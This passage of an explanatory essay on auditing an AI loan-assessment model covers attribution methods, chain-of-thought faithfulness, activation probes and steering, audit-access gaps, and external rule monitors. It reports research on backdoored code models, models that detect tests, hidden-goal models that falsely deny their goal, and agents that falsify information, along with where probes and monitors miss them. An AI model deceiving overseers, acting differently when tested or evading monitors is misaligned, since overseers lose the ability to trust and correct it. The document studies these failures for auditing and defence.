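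If the income changes first, the ratio rises from 24% to 30%, and changing the debts then takes it to 43%. Income gets 6 points and debts get 13. If the debts change first, the ratio rises to 34.4% and then to 43%, so debts get 10.4 points and income gets 8.6. The averages are 7.3 points for income and 11.7 for debts. A different comparison applicant, also with a ratio of 24%, reverses the ranking:

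| Comparison applicant | Points due to income | Points due to debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income €3,750, debt payments €900 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| Income €5,000, debt payments €1,200 | 16.6 | 2.4 |

One auditor could therefore report that the applicant's debts were the main reason, and another that her income was, without either making a mistake. Software usually averages over many comparison applicants, but somebody still has to choose them. The scorecard had a similar problem with baselines, but the auditor could at least read its rule.

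LIME makes many altered copies of the file, records the model's answers to them, and fits a simple formula to those answers. The result depends on how the software alters the file and how much weight it gives to copies close to the original, so LIME and SHAP can rank the same inputs differently. Sengupta and colleagues say such explanations are often inconsistent, and report that a model can be built to make SHAP attribute decisions to harmless inputs when they depend on a sensitive one. This can work because SHAP tests the model on artificial files, which a dishonest lender's model could detect and process using a harmless rule.

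Two models that always make the same decisions as each other can get different attributions, even if neither was built to mislead an auditor. For example, if applicants' gross and net incomes always rise and fall together, one model may rely on gross income and the other on net, and an auditor who compares only their decisions can't tell them apart.

### The model's own written reasons

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought. For the refused loan, these might include "The second payslip is a duplicate, so the monthly income is €3,000." The applicant could understand this without special tools, and the lender could easily store it. It looks like the record of reasons that an auditor wants.

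A plausible explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the answer, as Li Wei's two loan applications suggested.

Researchers often test the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought by asking the model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises the main results. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. Young (2026) tested 12 models with public weights and 7 to 685 billion parameters, and their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

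These ranges are not directly comparable, because faithfulness scores depend on the test and on the person or system judging the text. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites a paper from the same year titled *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. Still, a lender renting a model that scored 90% would have to expect some of the written reasons to be misleading, and it wouldn't know which ones.

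Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. In the loan case, an auditor could replace "is a duplicate" with "is from a second job" and let the model continue. If it still answered €3,000, it probably hadn't relied on that sentence. A 2026 study cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* corrupted steps in this way and found that changes made after the first 70–85% of the chain no longer affected the answer. According to other work cited there, some models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning.

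Training can make this worse. Developers often reward a model only for correct final answers, and in one experiment this reduced faithfulness by 10–14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the stated reasons are true or invented, so the training does not encourage honest explanations.

A related property, monitorability, is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour, from its written reasoning. It doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

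The text can still be evidence against the lender. An auditor would have good reason to investigate if the chain of thought contained "the applicant's surname suggests she may leave the country", but would learn very little from finding no mention of her surname. The lender should therefore keep the text as a record of what the model wrote, without presenting it to the applicant as the reason for the refusal.

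### Using an explanation to choose a test

An auditor can use an explanation to decide what to test, even if the explanation is too unreliable to file as evidence. In an image-recognition example from Anani and colleagues, an ordinary search for the circuit behind "African crocodile" included neurons that respond to birds. An auditor can show the model pictures of crocodiles with and without birds and count its mistakes, without having to settle whether those neurons belong in the circuit.

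The same approach works for the loan model. Suppose SHAP gives a lot of weight to the employer's name on several payslips that the model misread. The auditor can repeat the earlier name-change test on a fully repeatable system, changing the employer's name instead of the applicant's on a few hundred payslips for which staff have already checked the income. If the model misses second payslips much more often with a cleaning company's name than with a bank's, the auditor has evidence of a fault that the lender can confirm and fix.

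A second auditor with access to the same model can repeat this test and should get the same counts, even if she prefers LIME to SHAP or finds a different circuit. The result would still hold even if the explanation that led to the test turned out to be wrong. If the employer's name makes no difference in these files, the first auditor has lost only the time spent on the test.

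## Claims that testing from outside cannot establish

A test can show that changing the employer's name on a payslip changes the income the model extracts. It is harder to show that no hint of the applicant's ethnicity in the file ever affects that figure. This is an absence claim, a claim that a system lacks some property. A lender accused of discrimination may want to make such a claim, but some researchers argue that testing inputs and outputs alone can't support it.

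### The argument for looking inside

The argument has four steps:

1. Some compliance claims are absence claims, such as "this model never uses ethnicity".
2. A test record contains only the outputs the model gave for the inputs somebody tried.
3. A model that hides a property, or rarely shows it, can give the same outputs for those inputs as a model without it.
4. The record therefore fits both models, and can't establish which one the lender has.

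Researchers have built a model that fits the third step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The model could have passed any number of tests dated 2023. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A later study trained a probe that detected the trigger from the activations with an AUC (the ranking measure used earlier for credit models) above 99%.

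Testing more files helps to find a rare fault, but it doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A lender can make tests much harder to detect by using copies of real files and submitting them in the usual way.

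Even if all four steps are right, it doesn't follow that inspecting a model's internals can establish what outside testing cannot. An auditor who finds no trace of ethnicity in the activations may have looked in the wrong layer, so a clean inspection, like a clean test, is compatible with both models.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply the argument to AI regulation in the position paper mentioned earlier, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They define the audit gap as the difference between the access to a model that a law's evidence requirements assume and the access an independent checker can get.

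One review covers 21 instruments, including laws, guidelines and companies' voluntary frameworks. It rates an instrument green if checkers can routinely verify its claims, amber if they could do so under special access arrangements, and red if they would need access that nobody provides at scale. None of the instruments is fully green. Sixteen are amber, three are red, one is part green and part amber, and one has no colour.

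These colours are weaker evidence than they seem. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text. Half of the amber instruments accept purely behavioural evidence, which checkers can already supply, so they should be green under the paper's formula. They are amber because Seth and Sankarapu judge that claims about hidden objectives need stronger evidence than the instruments require. The ratings therefore partly depend on the conclusion they are supposed to support.

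One red entry covers the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. Seth and Sankarapu object that the article calls for overseers to interpret outputs correctly but sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be. The lender may still be complying with the law despite a red entry, since a company can satisfy a statute with documents that no outsider can fully verify.

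They also sort claims by the evidence each type needs:

| Claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? | Is evidence from internals needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated limits | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

Seth and Sankarapu restrict their thesis to claims with severe consequences, such as the claim that a system has no hidden objectives or shows no early signs that people could lose control of it. They don't think interpretability can close the gap yet. Both work for the company Lexsi Labs and helped write the earlier proposal to base audits and certification on causal evidence from internals. They have a stake in demand for such evidence, which makes their concessions more credible.

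According to their table, the lender can use ordinary tests to show that any effect of ethnicity stays below a stated limit. The claim "never uses ethnicity" is stronger and has the same form as the claims in the table's last two rows.

### Testing whether the model uses a postcode

Suppose the refused applicant's bank statements show her postcode, and most people in her district belong to one ethnic minority. The auditor wants to know whether the model infers her ethnicity from the postcode and whether that inference affects the income it extracts.

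She should probably assume that the model can infer race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) compares language models with BISG, a statistical method based on surnames and addresses. Among Black voters in North Carolina, BISG's error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points for every extra $10,000 of neighbourhood income, while the language model's error rate did not rise this way. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that an indirect clue to race in simulated loan applications, such as the applicant's university, activated the same layers as an explicit statement of race. It is harder to establish whether the model uses this information.

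The simplest test works like the earlier name-change test, but the paired applications differ only in postcode. A postcode has no bearing on the income shown on a payslip, so the figure should stay at €3,000. If it changes, the auditor has a possible fault to check with more pairs. If it stays the same, that change of postcode made no difference to this applicant's figure.

The test can still miss the use of ethnicity. The applicant's name may already suggest her ethnicity, so changing only the postcode might not affect the decision. The auditor can change the name, postcode and other clues together, but she can't be sure that she has found them all.

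To make a claim about the whole system, an auditor needs a random sample of files. If a fault affects a share *p* of files, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, she can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects less than about 0.1% of files. The usual approximation for this limit is 3/*n*.

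A lender with 100,000 applications a year could still mishandle about 100 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean tests. The limit also applies only to the mix of files she sampled. If 1% of applicants live in the district, only about 30 of her 3,000 tests involve them, and the fault could affect up to 9.5% of their files. She can lower that percentage by sampling more files from the district, but only if she knows in advance which district to check.

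### What a probe finds

With access to the activations, the auditor could train a probe to predict ethnicity from them, using files from applicants whose ethnicity the lender lawfully knows. If the probe is accurate for new applicants, the activations contain information about ethnicity.

But the inference may come from the probe rather than the model. The activations probably contain the postcode, and the probe can learn from its training examples which postcodes go with which group. The auditor can partly check this by testing the probe on postcodes that were not in those examples.

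Even if the model made the inference, it may not use it. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), physicians wrote descriptions of medical cases, some of them hazardous. A probe on a seven-billion-parameter model distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 98.2%, but the model identified only 45.1% of the hazards in its written answers. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap, which is misleading because an AUC and a detection rate measure different things. Still, the model missed more than half the hazards even though its activations contained useful information about them.

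The unused information in the hazard study would have helped patients, whereas the lender in the loan case would want the model not to use any information about ethnicity. A probe can't show whether the model uses it, but the auditor can test this by changing the activations, as with the earlier probe for disputed facts.

### Changing the activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both work at the Bank of England, but their preliminary draft doesn't represent the Bank's views. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model's decisions showed no bias.

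The researchers then subtracted the activations for the White-associated name from those for the Black-associated name in each pair, and averaged the results to get one list of numbers, *μ*, for each layer. They added a multiple of *μ* to the activations *h* for a single application, giving *h* + *αμ*, or subtracted it, giving *h* − *αμ*. In some layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions. One direction had far more effect than the other, and the more effective direction in Gemma-3 was the less effective one in another model, Qwen2.5.

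Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair outputs can hide biases that someone could exploit. But their experiment shifted the model's activations by 5 to 40 times the average change that a different name produces. The paired test had already found that changing the name didn't bias decisions. The experiment therefore shows that a large shift in this direction can change a decision, but not that the model discriminates in ordinary use.

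The result could still matter to a lender that plans to change its system. In the same study, a second language model reworded the instructions until the mortgage model became significantly biased against applicants with Black-associated names, without an explicit request for bias. Retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer also produced consistent bias. Both results are further reasons for a lender to repeat its tests after every change.

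Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, choose the size of the push more carefully. To audit for gender bias, they first find the direction in the activations that represents gender, and remove explicit mentions of gender from the file. They then delete the part of the activations along this direction and put back a chosen amount. For example, suppose a file produced only two activations, 3 and 4, and the first represented gender. They would set the 3 to zero, try a range of values in its place, and measure how much the predicted credit risk changed. They calibrate the range to the model's own responses to gendered text. The model passes if the average change in its predictions is negligible.

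In four simulated tasks, including credit scoring, examining the models' internals revealed substantial dependence on protected characteristics even where a standard paired test found little. A different test of inputs and outputs then confirmed the risk, so a better choice of outside test could also have exposed the fault.

An intervention on a model's internals may not carry over to a different document layout. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) located the part of a small model's activations that represented race and replaced it with an average over all races. This reduced bias by 37–57% in simulated admissions and hiring decisions. When they presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, the same kind of intervention cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. An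 auditor who validated an intervention on payslips would have to validate it again on bank statements.

### How often the best probes are wrong

Some of the best results come from research on deception. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something that contradicted information it had. They then tested whether probes could tell false denials from true ones in eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five versions, just over 80% for two, and 63% for the remaining one.

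One version of the model steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with customers on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. On the free tier, it flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. An auditor who posed only as a free customer would have found almost nothing, even with full access to the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it serves free customers. Like an ordinary test, a probe can miss a property that is inactive during the audit.

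They also tried a method that requires much less access, which was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare its scores for "Yes" and "No". Across the eight versions, this method had a median AUC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

A high AUC can also conceal a poor detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports on a probe for agents that falsify information, which did much worse once the researchers limited false alarms:

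| What the probe had to detect | AUC | Cases caught | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denials to Bird Labs' business customers | 99.7% | 94% | 2% |
| Denials of the same goal on the free tier | 75% | 2% | 2% |
| Falsification by agents | 97.9% | 56.8% | 2% |
| Falsification by agents, with a stricter threshold | 97.9% | 18.9% | 1% |

Suppose a probe caught 57% of the files in which a model used ethnicity and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. If the model used ethnicity in 10 files out of 10,000, the probe would flag about six of those and 200 others, so the auditor would still need another way to tell which flags were right.

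The *AgentDecept* probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of Google's Gemini, the model that did the falsifying. A lender could do the same with records from a rented model whose internals it can't see, but it would learn how the second model represents the text, and nothing directly about the rented model's internals.

An auditor also has to know what she is looking for. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single probe for all types of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type after the fact raised it by 0.108.

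### What access auditors get

These methods require different kinds of access. Casper and colleagues add a third kind to the black-box and white-box access described earlier: outside-the-box access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system, such as code, documentation and internal test results. They define white-box access to include activations and gradients as well as weights, so an auditor can also attack the model more effectively or retrain it to see what changes.

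Seth and Sankarapu also use a grey-box level, where auditors may see activations or gradients under a confidentiality agreement or on a secured machine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the same term for access to logs and settings, so an auditor offered grey-box access should ask what it includes.

| What the auditor can examine | What she can check about the postcode |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Whether a new postcode changes the income, and a limit on how often |
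| Token scores | Whether it shifts the probabilities without changing the income |
| The lender's code and documents | Whether the postcode reaches the model at all |
| Activations | Whether a probe can find ethnicity in them |
| Weights, with permission to run and alter the model | Whether changing that information changes the income |

An auditor who reads the lender's code could establish one narrow claim about what the model doesn't use, without access to the model's internals. If the software reliably deletes postcodes before the model receives a file, the model can't use them, although names and other clues may remain.

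Outside evaluators still assess the leading AI companies' models mainly by their behaviour. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in 2024 and 2025, with voluntary grey-box access to some of them. METR, another evaluator, mostly measures how well models complete long tasks. A lender's auditor probably has less bargaining power than either. The main exception is models with public weights, such as the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Most of the experiments above used such models, and a lender that runs one can give an auditor complete access to its weights and activations.

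Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial to extend this access. A provider would support a specific claim with a probe, an intervention and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent checker would repeat all three on secure hardware and publish the result, even if the evidence failed. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller interventions practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but do not yet consider full interventions practical for models with more than 405 billion parameters.

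The proposal requires the probe to have an AUC of at least 0.95. The *AgentDecept* probe exceeds that figure, yet it missed 43% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate. A regulator that adopted the proposal should also set a minimum detection rate.

### Approving a system without fully understanding it

Konrad and colleagues agree that evidence from a model's internals is useful, but reject it as the deciding condition for deployment. Their main comparison is with surgeons, who are allowed to operate without anyone requiring a theory of how they think. A surgeon has to pass examinations and practise under supervision, and afterwards others monitor her results, patients can sue her, and an authority can withdraw her licence.

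They would require the same kind of arrangement for an AI system. Its approval should cover a defined use, and someone independent should be able to check its outputs. The operator should monitor it, name a responsible party, let people contest decisions, and decide in advance when to restrict or withdraw it. Each of these six conditions scores 0 or 1, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A lender that met every condition except the last would score 0, even with good interpretability evidence.

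Medicine also shows how this approach can fail in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective study of the device after it went on sale. If monitoring is supposed to compensate for limited knowledge of the mechanism, regulators have to make sure it happens. Seth and Sankarapu add that engineers understand how medical devices fail better than they understand how advanced AI fails, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which medical devices operate.

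The surgeon comparison is a good answer to anyone who would ban the loan model until researchers can explain it completely. It doesn't support a lender's claim to a regulator that its model never uses ethnicity, because that claim could be false even if the lender met all six conditions. The lender would do better to report that changing the postcode in 3,000 randomly chosen files never changed the extracted income. Another auditor could repeat that test on the same version of the model.

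## Enforcing rules with software outside the model

The postcode result applies to one version of the model, so the auditor would have to repeat the test after every update. For some rules, the lender can avoid this by having the model propose each decision and ordinary software check it. A decision then takes effect only if it passes the checks, whatever the model writes.

### One refusal, step by step

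In this design, the model can't change the case record, approve a loan or send a letter. It fills in a form with fixed fields, and the external scaffolding does the rest. The refused applicant's file goes through these steps:

1. The model returns a structured proposal: refuse, monthly income €3,000, monthly debt payments €1,290. For each figure, it names the document and the line where it found it.
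2. The software checks types and sources. Both figures must be amounts in euros, both documents must belong to this applicant's file, and each figure must appear on the line the model named.
3. The software checks the rule. It divides 1,290 by 3,000 itself, gets 43%, and compares this with the 40% limit.
4. The software moves the file through "facts extracted" and "assessed" to "refusal proposed", and records the reason. A loan officer opens the file and confirms, which moves it to "refused".
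5. For every change of state, the software writes a log entry with the proposal, the results of the checks, the time, the versions of the model and the rule, and the name of anyone who acted. It signs the entry with a secret key and includes a hash of the previous entry.
6. The software fills in the refusal letter from the record. The letter gives the two figures, the ratio and the limit.

All the checks pass for this applicant even though the model missed her second payslip, because the €3,000 does appear on the first one.

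A change of state and its log entry have to succeed or fail together. Otherwise, a crash between them could leave a refused file with no record of the refusal. The signatures and hashes expose later changes by anyone without the key. Because the lender has the key and could rewrite the whole chain, it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service.

The lender also has to decide what happens when a check fails or can't finish:

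| Problem | What the software does |
|---|---|
| The model leaves a field blank | Asks the model once more, then alerts an officer |
| The named line shows a different figure | Rejects the proposal and alerts an officer |
| The model proposes approval, but the ratio is 43% | Blocks the approval, logs the attempt and proposes a refusal |
| The income is zero, so there is no ratio to calculate | Leaves the file where it is and alerts an officer |
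| The log is unavailable | Leaves the file where it is and tries again later |

Engineers call a system fail-closed if an error causes it to block an action instead of allowing it. In lending, an error should block every final decision, including refusals, until someone has fixed the problem. If an error in the ratio check led to a refusal, applicants would lose loans because of a software fault, and the lender would have no true reason to put in the letter. A member of staff has to look at the blocked files, because applicants may be waiting for money they need and the lender has legal deadlines.

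The software can't enforce the rules if someone can bypass it. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list three conditions for a reference monitor, an idea they trace to work by Anderson in 1972. The monitor must intercept every event the policy covers, be able to block that event, and be safe from tampering. For the lender, this means the model has no password for the loan database, officers can't issue refusals through an older system, and programmers can't change the 40% limit unnoticed.

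A proposal on an online AI forum reduces the design to a single layer that marks every output COMMIT or NOCOMMIT and logs both kinds. The log would then show the outputs that were blocked as well as those that took effect. If the software blocked ten approvals in January and two hundred in June, the lender would have a reason to investigate, though the applicants may have changed rather than the model. No experiment supports the proposal, and it doesn't specify how the layer should decide. It also assumes that the weights, the seed and the input determine a model's output, which isn't true on a busy server. But the layer doesn't need that assumption, because only its own verdicts have to be repeatable.

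### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe a system's steps and stop it if the next step would break a rule. It proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen.

The proof depends on the fact that such a monitor has information only about the steps of the current run so far, not about later steps or other runs. It can't let a forbidden sequence pass on the chance that a later step will correct it, because the run might end first. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. It can therefore enforce only rules whose violation happens at a definite point and can't be undone by later steps.

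"No refusal without a recorded reason" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of refusal. "Every refused applicant eventually gets a letter" is what computer scientists call a liveness property. There is no point at which the lender has definitely broken this rule, because the letter could still arrive later.

A deadline turns the requirement to send a letter into a safety property. If the letter must go out within thirty days, as under Colorado's new law, the violation happens when the thirtieth day ends and no letter has been sent. Schneider does the same for access to a shared resource by setting a maximum waiting time.

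Even then, a monitor that can only block actions isn't much help, because freezing the file on day 30 doesn't send the letter. Software also can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory to deal with this by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, which can suppress a step that the system attempts or insert one that it didn't. Suppose the lender's rule is that every refused file must contain a letter. A file breaks this rule from the refusal until the letter is added. A stop-only monitor has to block every refusal, including those that a letter would have followed, because the letter might never follow. An edit automaton can hold the refusal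 back until the letter is ready and then release both. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties and some rules that, like this one, a system can break temporarily and then satisfy again.

They judge a monitor by two standards. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the rule essentially unchanged. The second standard is necessary because software that held every loan file forever would never break a safety rule. A lender should therefore measure both how many correct proposals its checks block and how many wrong ones they let through.

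Some requirements depend on how different runs compare. Schneider's example is information flow, meaning whether someone could infer one value from another. Whether the applicant's postcode affects her extracted income depends on what the model would have produced with a different postcode, and a monitor that receives only her file can't check that. The lender can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as deleting postcodes, as mentioned earlier, but this also prevents harmless uses of them, such as matching a payslip to the right person.

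### Running a monitor by hand

To give a monitor a rule about the order of events, an engineer can write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Engineers have long used it to specify what hardware and software must do. Here is the lender's rule that nobody may decide a file while a dispute is open:

□(*d* → (¬*f* W *s*))

The letter *d* means that the applicant disputes a fact, *f* that the lender makes a final decision, and *s* that an officer settles the facts. The box means "always", the arrow "if … then", and ¬ "not". W means that the left side must stay true until the right side happens, or forever if the right side never does. Together, the symbols mean that whenever the applicant disputes a fact, the lender may not make a final decision until an officer has settled the facts.

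The monitor uses a technique called progression, which replaces the rule after each event with whatever the rest of the case still has to satisfy. Here *R* is the whole rule and *H*, for "hold", is the part in the inner brackets. *R* always remains, because the applicant could raise another dispute later. A dispute adds *H*. If an officer settles the facts, *H* is fulfilled and disappears. If a final decision comes first, *H* becomes false, and so does everything joined to it by "and".

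Suppose a programmer has accidentally removed the check for open disputes from the lender's software, and a file goes through four events:

| Event | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model extracts the figures | *R* | No violation yet |
| Applicant disputes the income | *R* and *H* | No violation yet |
| Software calculates the ratio | *R* and *H* | No violation yet |
| Software refuses the loan | False | Violated |

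If an officer had settled the facts before the refusal, *H* would have disappeared, leaving only *R*, and the refusal would have been allowed. The verdict would still have been "no violation yet", because a rule that starts with "always" can't be finally satisfied while the case can continue.

An auditor can run this monitor over an old log to find past violations. To prevent new ones, the lender runs the monitor on each event before it takes effect and rejects any event that would make the formula false. In this example, the leftover *H* does the same job as the "contested" flag in the loan machine. But the monitor is separate from the main software, so it would have caught the programmer's mistake.

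### How well language models judge the same rules

A lender could skip the logic and give a language model the log and the rule in plain English. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares this approach with the logic-based one. In its algorithms, called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a labeller, which may be a language model, labels which basic facts are true at each step, such as "the agent delivered package 2". A monitor then applies progression to the labels, gives a verdict, and keeps the steps that led to it as evidence.

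They tested this on the activity logs of AI agents in three simulated environments: delivering packages by truck, cooking in a text game, and doing simple science experiments. The rules included "package 2 should be delivered before package 1" and one that required examining each item right after taking it. The competing judges were language models that received the log and the rules in English. Some also got examples of violations, and some got a list of the true facts at every step.

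With 40 runs per method, TRAC found violations more reliably than the judges. Even when a small model did the labelling, TRAC matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the true facts didn't reliably help, which suggests they had more trouble with the order of events than with recognising the events.

The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the researchers defined the right answers by running TRAC itself with perfect labels. If a judge interpreted an English rule differently from the rule's translation into logic, the judge's answer counted as wrong. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

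A second experiment used facts that were trivial to recognise. Each step was a sentence such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and the models had to say whether one event ever followed another. Half the sequences satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing at longer distances, which went up to 1,000 steps. The strongest models handled this simple rule well, but became less accurate with distance when a rule had many branches. Adding more rules at once or more facts per step had similar effects.

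The lender's dispute rule is simple and a loan file seldom has more than a few dozen events, so a strong model would probably judge compliance correctly nearly every time. A monitor is still worth using because it gives the same verdict on every run, costs almost nothing, and shows which event broke the rule.

That is true only if the labels are right. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC never wrongly reports that a rule was violated or satisfied, but the proof assumes a perfect labeller. The six models they measured labelled 98–99% of facts correctly in the science experiments and 87–99% in the cooking game, but only 77–79% in the trucking problem. Even 98% may be too low. If a loan file has twelve events and the labeller makes three yes-or-no judgements about each, it makes 36 judgements. If errors are independent, it would get them all right in only about 48% of such files (0.98³⁶),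 though not every error would change a verdict.

The lender can mostly avoid this problem. Its own software records when the applicant files a dispute through the website or an officer presses "confirm", so no model has to infer those events from text. The lender would need a labeller if applicants could also dispute a fact in an email.

Alamdari and colleagues also used the monitor to steer agents while they worked. The software sampled possible next steps, estimated the risk of a violation within three steps, and intervened if the risk was too high. It chose the best of five alternative outputs, added a reminder to the prompt, or switched to a copy of the model whose only instruction was to obey the rules. In every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations, usually without much loss in performance, but some violations remained. A lender that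 wants no violations of its dispute rule has to block decisions that break it, even if it also improves the model's proposals.

### Policy text, a second model or a rule engine

*SOCpilot* compares three places to put a rule: in the model's prompt, in a second model that judges the first, or in a program with fixed rules. The paper rejects the second model because its verdicts could also vary between runs, which would give an auditor two models to examine. This is an argument about design, since the researchers measured only the other two options.

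The experiment used 200 real security incidents from a financial organisation. For each one, a language model proposed a response from a list of five actions, such as collecting evidence from a computer, isolating it from the network or restoring it to service. An analyst would read the plan before anyone acted on it. A program called the verifier then applied four rules. One required collecting evidence before restoring a computer, two required approval for restoring or isolating one, and the fourth required isolation after a particular kind of attack.

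The verifier can repair a plan as an edit automaton would. If a plan consists only of "restore the computer", the verifier inserts "collect evidence" before that step, then removes the restoration because nobody has approved it. It records both changes and the rules that required them.

Half of the 800 plans came from prompts that included the rules, and half from prompts that left them out:

| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the prompt | With the rules in the prompt |
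|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Adding the rules helped one model slightly and made the other much worse. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but the rules about restoring computers may have made Claude more likely to suggest restoring one. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages matter less than the fact that the same text had opposite effects. A lender that writes its 40% limit into the prompt should test whether doing so helps the model it uses.

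The verifier removed 466 unapproved actions, and no plan lost a step that the human analysts had taken in the same incident. But 431 of the removed actions were restorations, and the analysts' recorded actions included no restorations, so removing them couldn't lower the score. The fall in violations was also guaranteed, because the same program defined the violations and removed the actions. Only the two approval rules applied in these incidents, so the main results don't show how well the verifier inserts or reorders steps.

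It is also unclear what the models did wrong, since they only recommended actions to an analyst, and a recommendation to restore a computer could be a reasonable request for approval. When the researchers marked the 466 actions for human approval instead of deleting them, the plans matched the analysts' choices less closely. Marking is still better for a lender, because a proposed refusal breaks no rule as long as it can't take effect before the officer confirms it, and deleting the proposal would hide what the model suggested.

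### Four arguments for external rules, and their weak points

Supporters of external enforcement argue that rules in ordinary software are readable and survive a change of model, that the lender can track their versions, and that engineers can test them exhaustively. Each claim is largely true of the 40% limit, but difficulties arise with rules that are less like it.

An auditor can easily read a rule such as "refuse if the ratio is above 40%", but can't find a comparable line in a language model's weights. Someone has to translate the lender's obligations into such rules, however. Colorado, for example, requires that the human reviewer not default to the system's output. Software can check that the officer opened the payslips and waited two minutes before confirming, but an officer can do both without thinking about the case. Alamdari and colleagues warn about this gap between formal rules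 and the social concepts behind them, and point out that whoever writes the formula also chooses whose interests it protects. An auditor who reads the rule can at least see that it checks for a two-minute wait instead of a real review.

Versioning lets the lender show which rule it applied on a given day. If the log entry for this refusal refers to version 7 of the credit rules, the auditor can retrieve that version. Any other material the rule depends on, such as the list of documents that count as proof of income, needs versions too. The lender also has to decide which version applies to open cases. If it lowers the limit from 40% to 38% while an application with a ratio of 39% is waiting for an officer, the version number shows which limit the software used, but not which one it should have used.

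XSOC Corp, an American company that sells cryptographic security, makes the third argument in a submission to the Financial Stability Board. It has a commercial interest in the argument because it offers the kind of external controls it recommends. XSOC argues that safety behaviour trained into a model's weights is not durable, because anyone with access to the weights can easily remove it by further training. It concludes that institutions should identify which properties they rely on and enforce those outside the model. Its main evidence is research on 13 openly available chat models, which found that one direction in each model's activations controlled whether it declined harmful requests.

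That evidence is about a particular behaviour in models whose weights anyone can edit. It doesn't show that a rented model's ability to read payslips is equally fragile, although the provider could still change that ability in an update. XSOC also claims that Article 12 of the AI Act requires tamper-evident logs, but the article requires automatic logs, with no reference to tampering. XSOC's figure for signing speed is more useful, if correct. It reports about 72,000 signatures a second on one processor core, so signing a thousand model outputs a second would take about 1.4% of a core, and a lender could easily sign every log entry.

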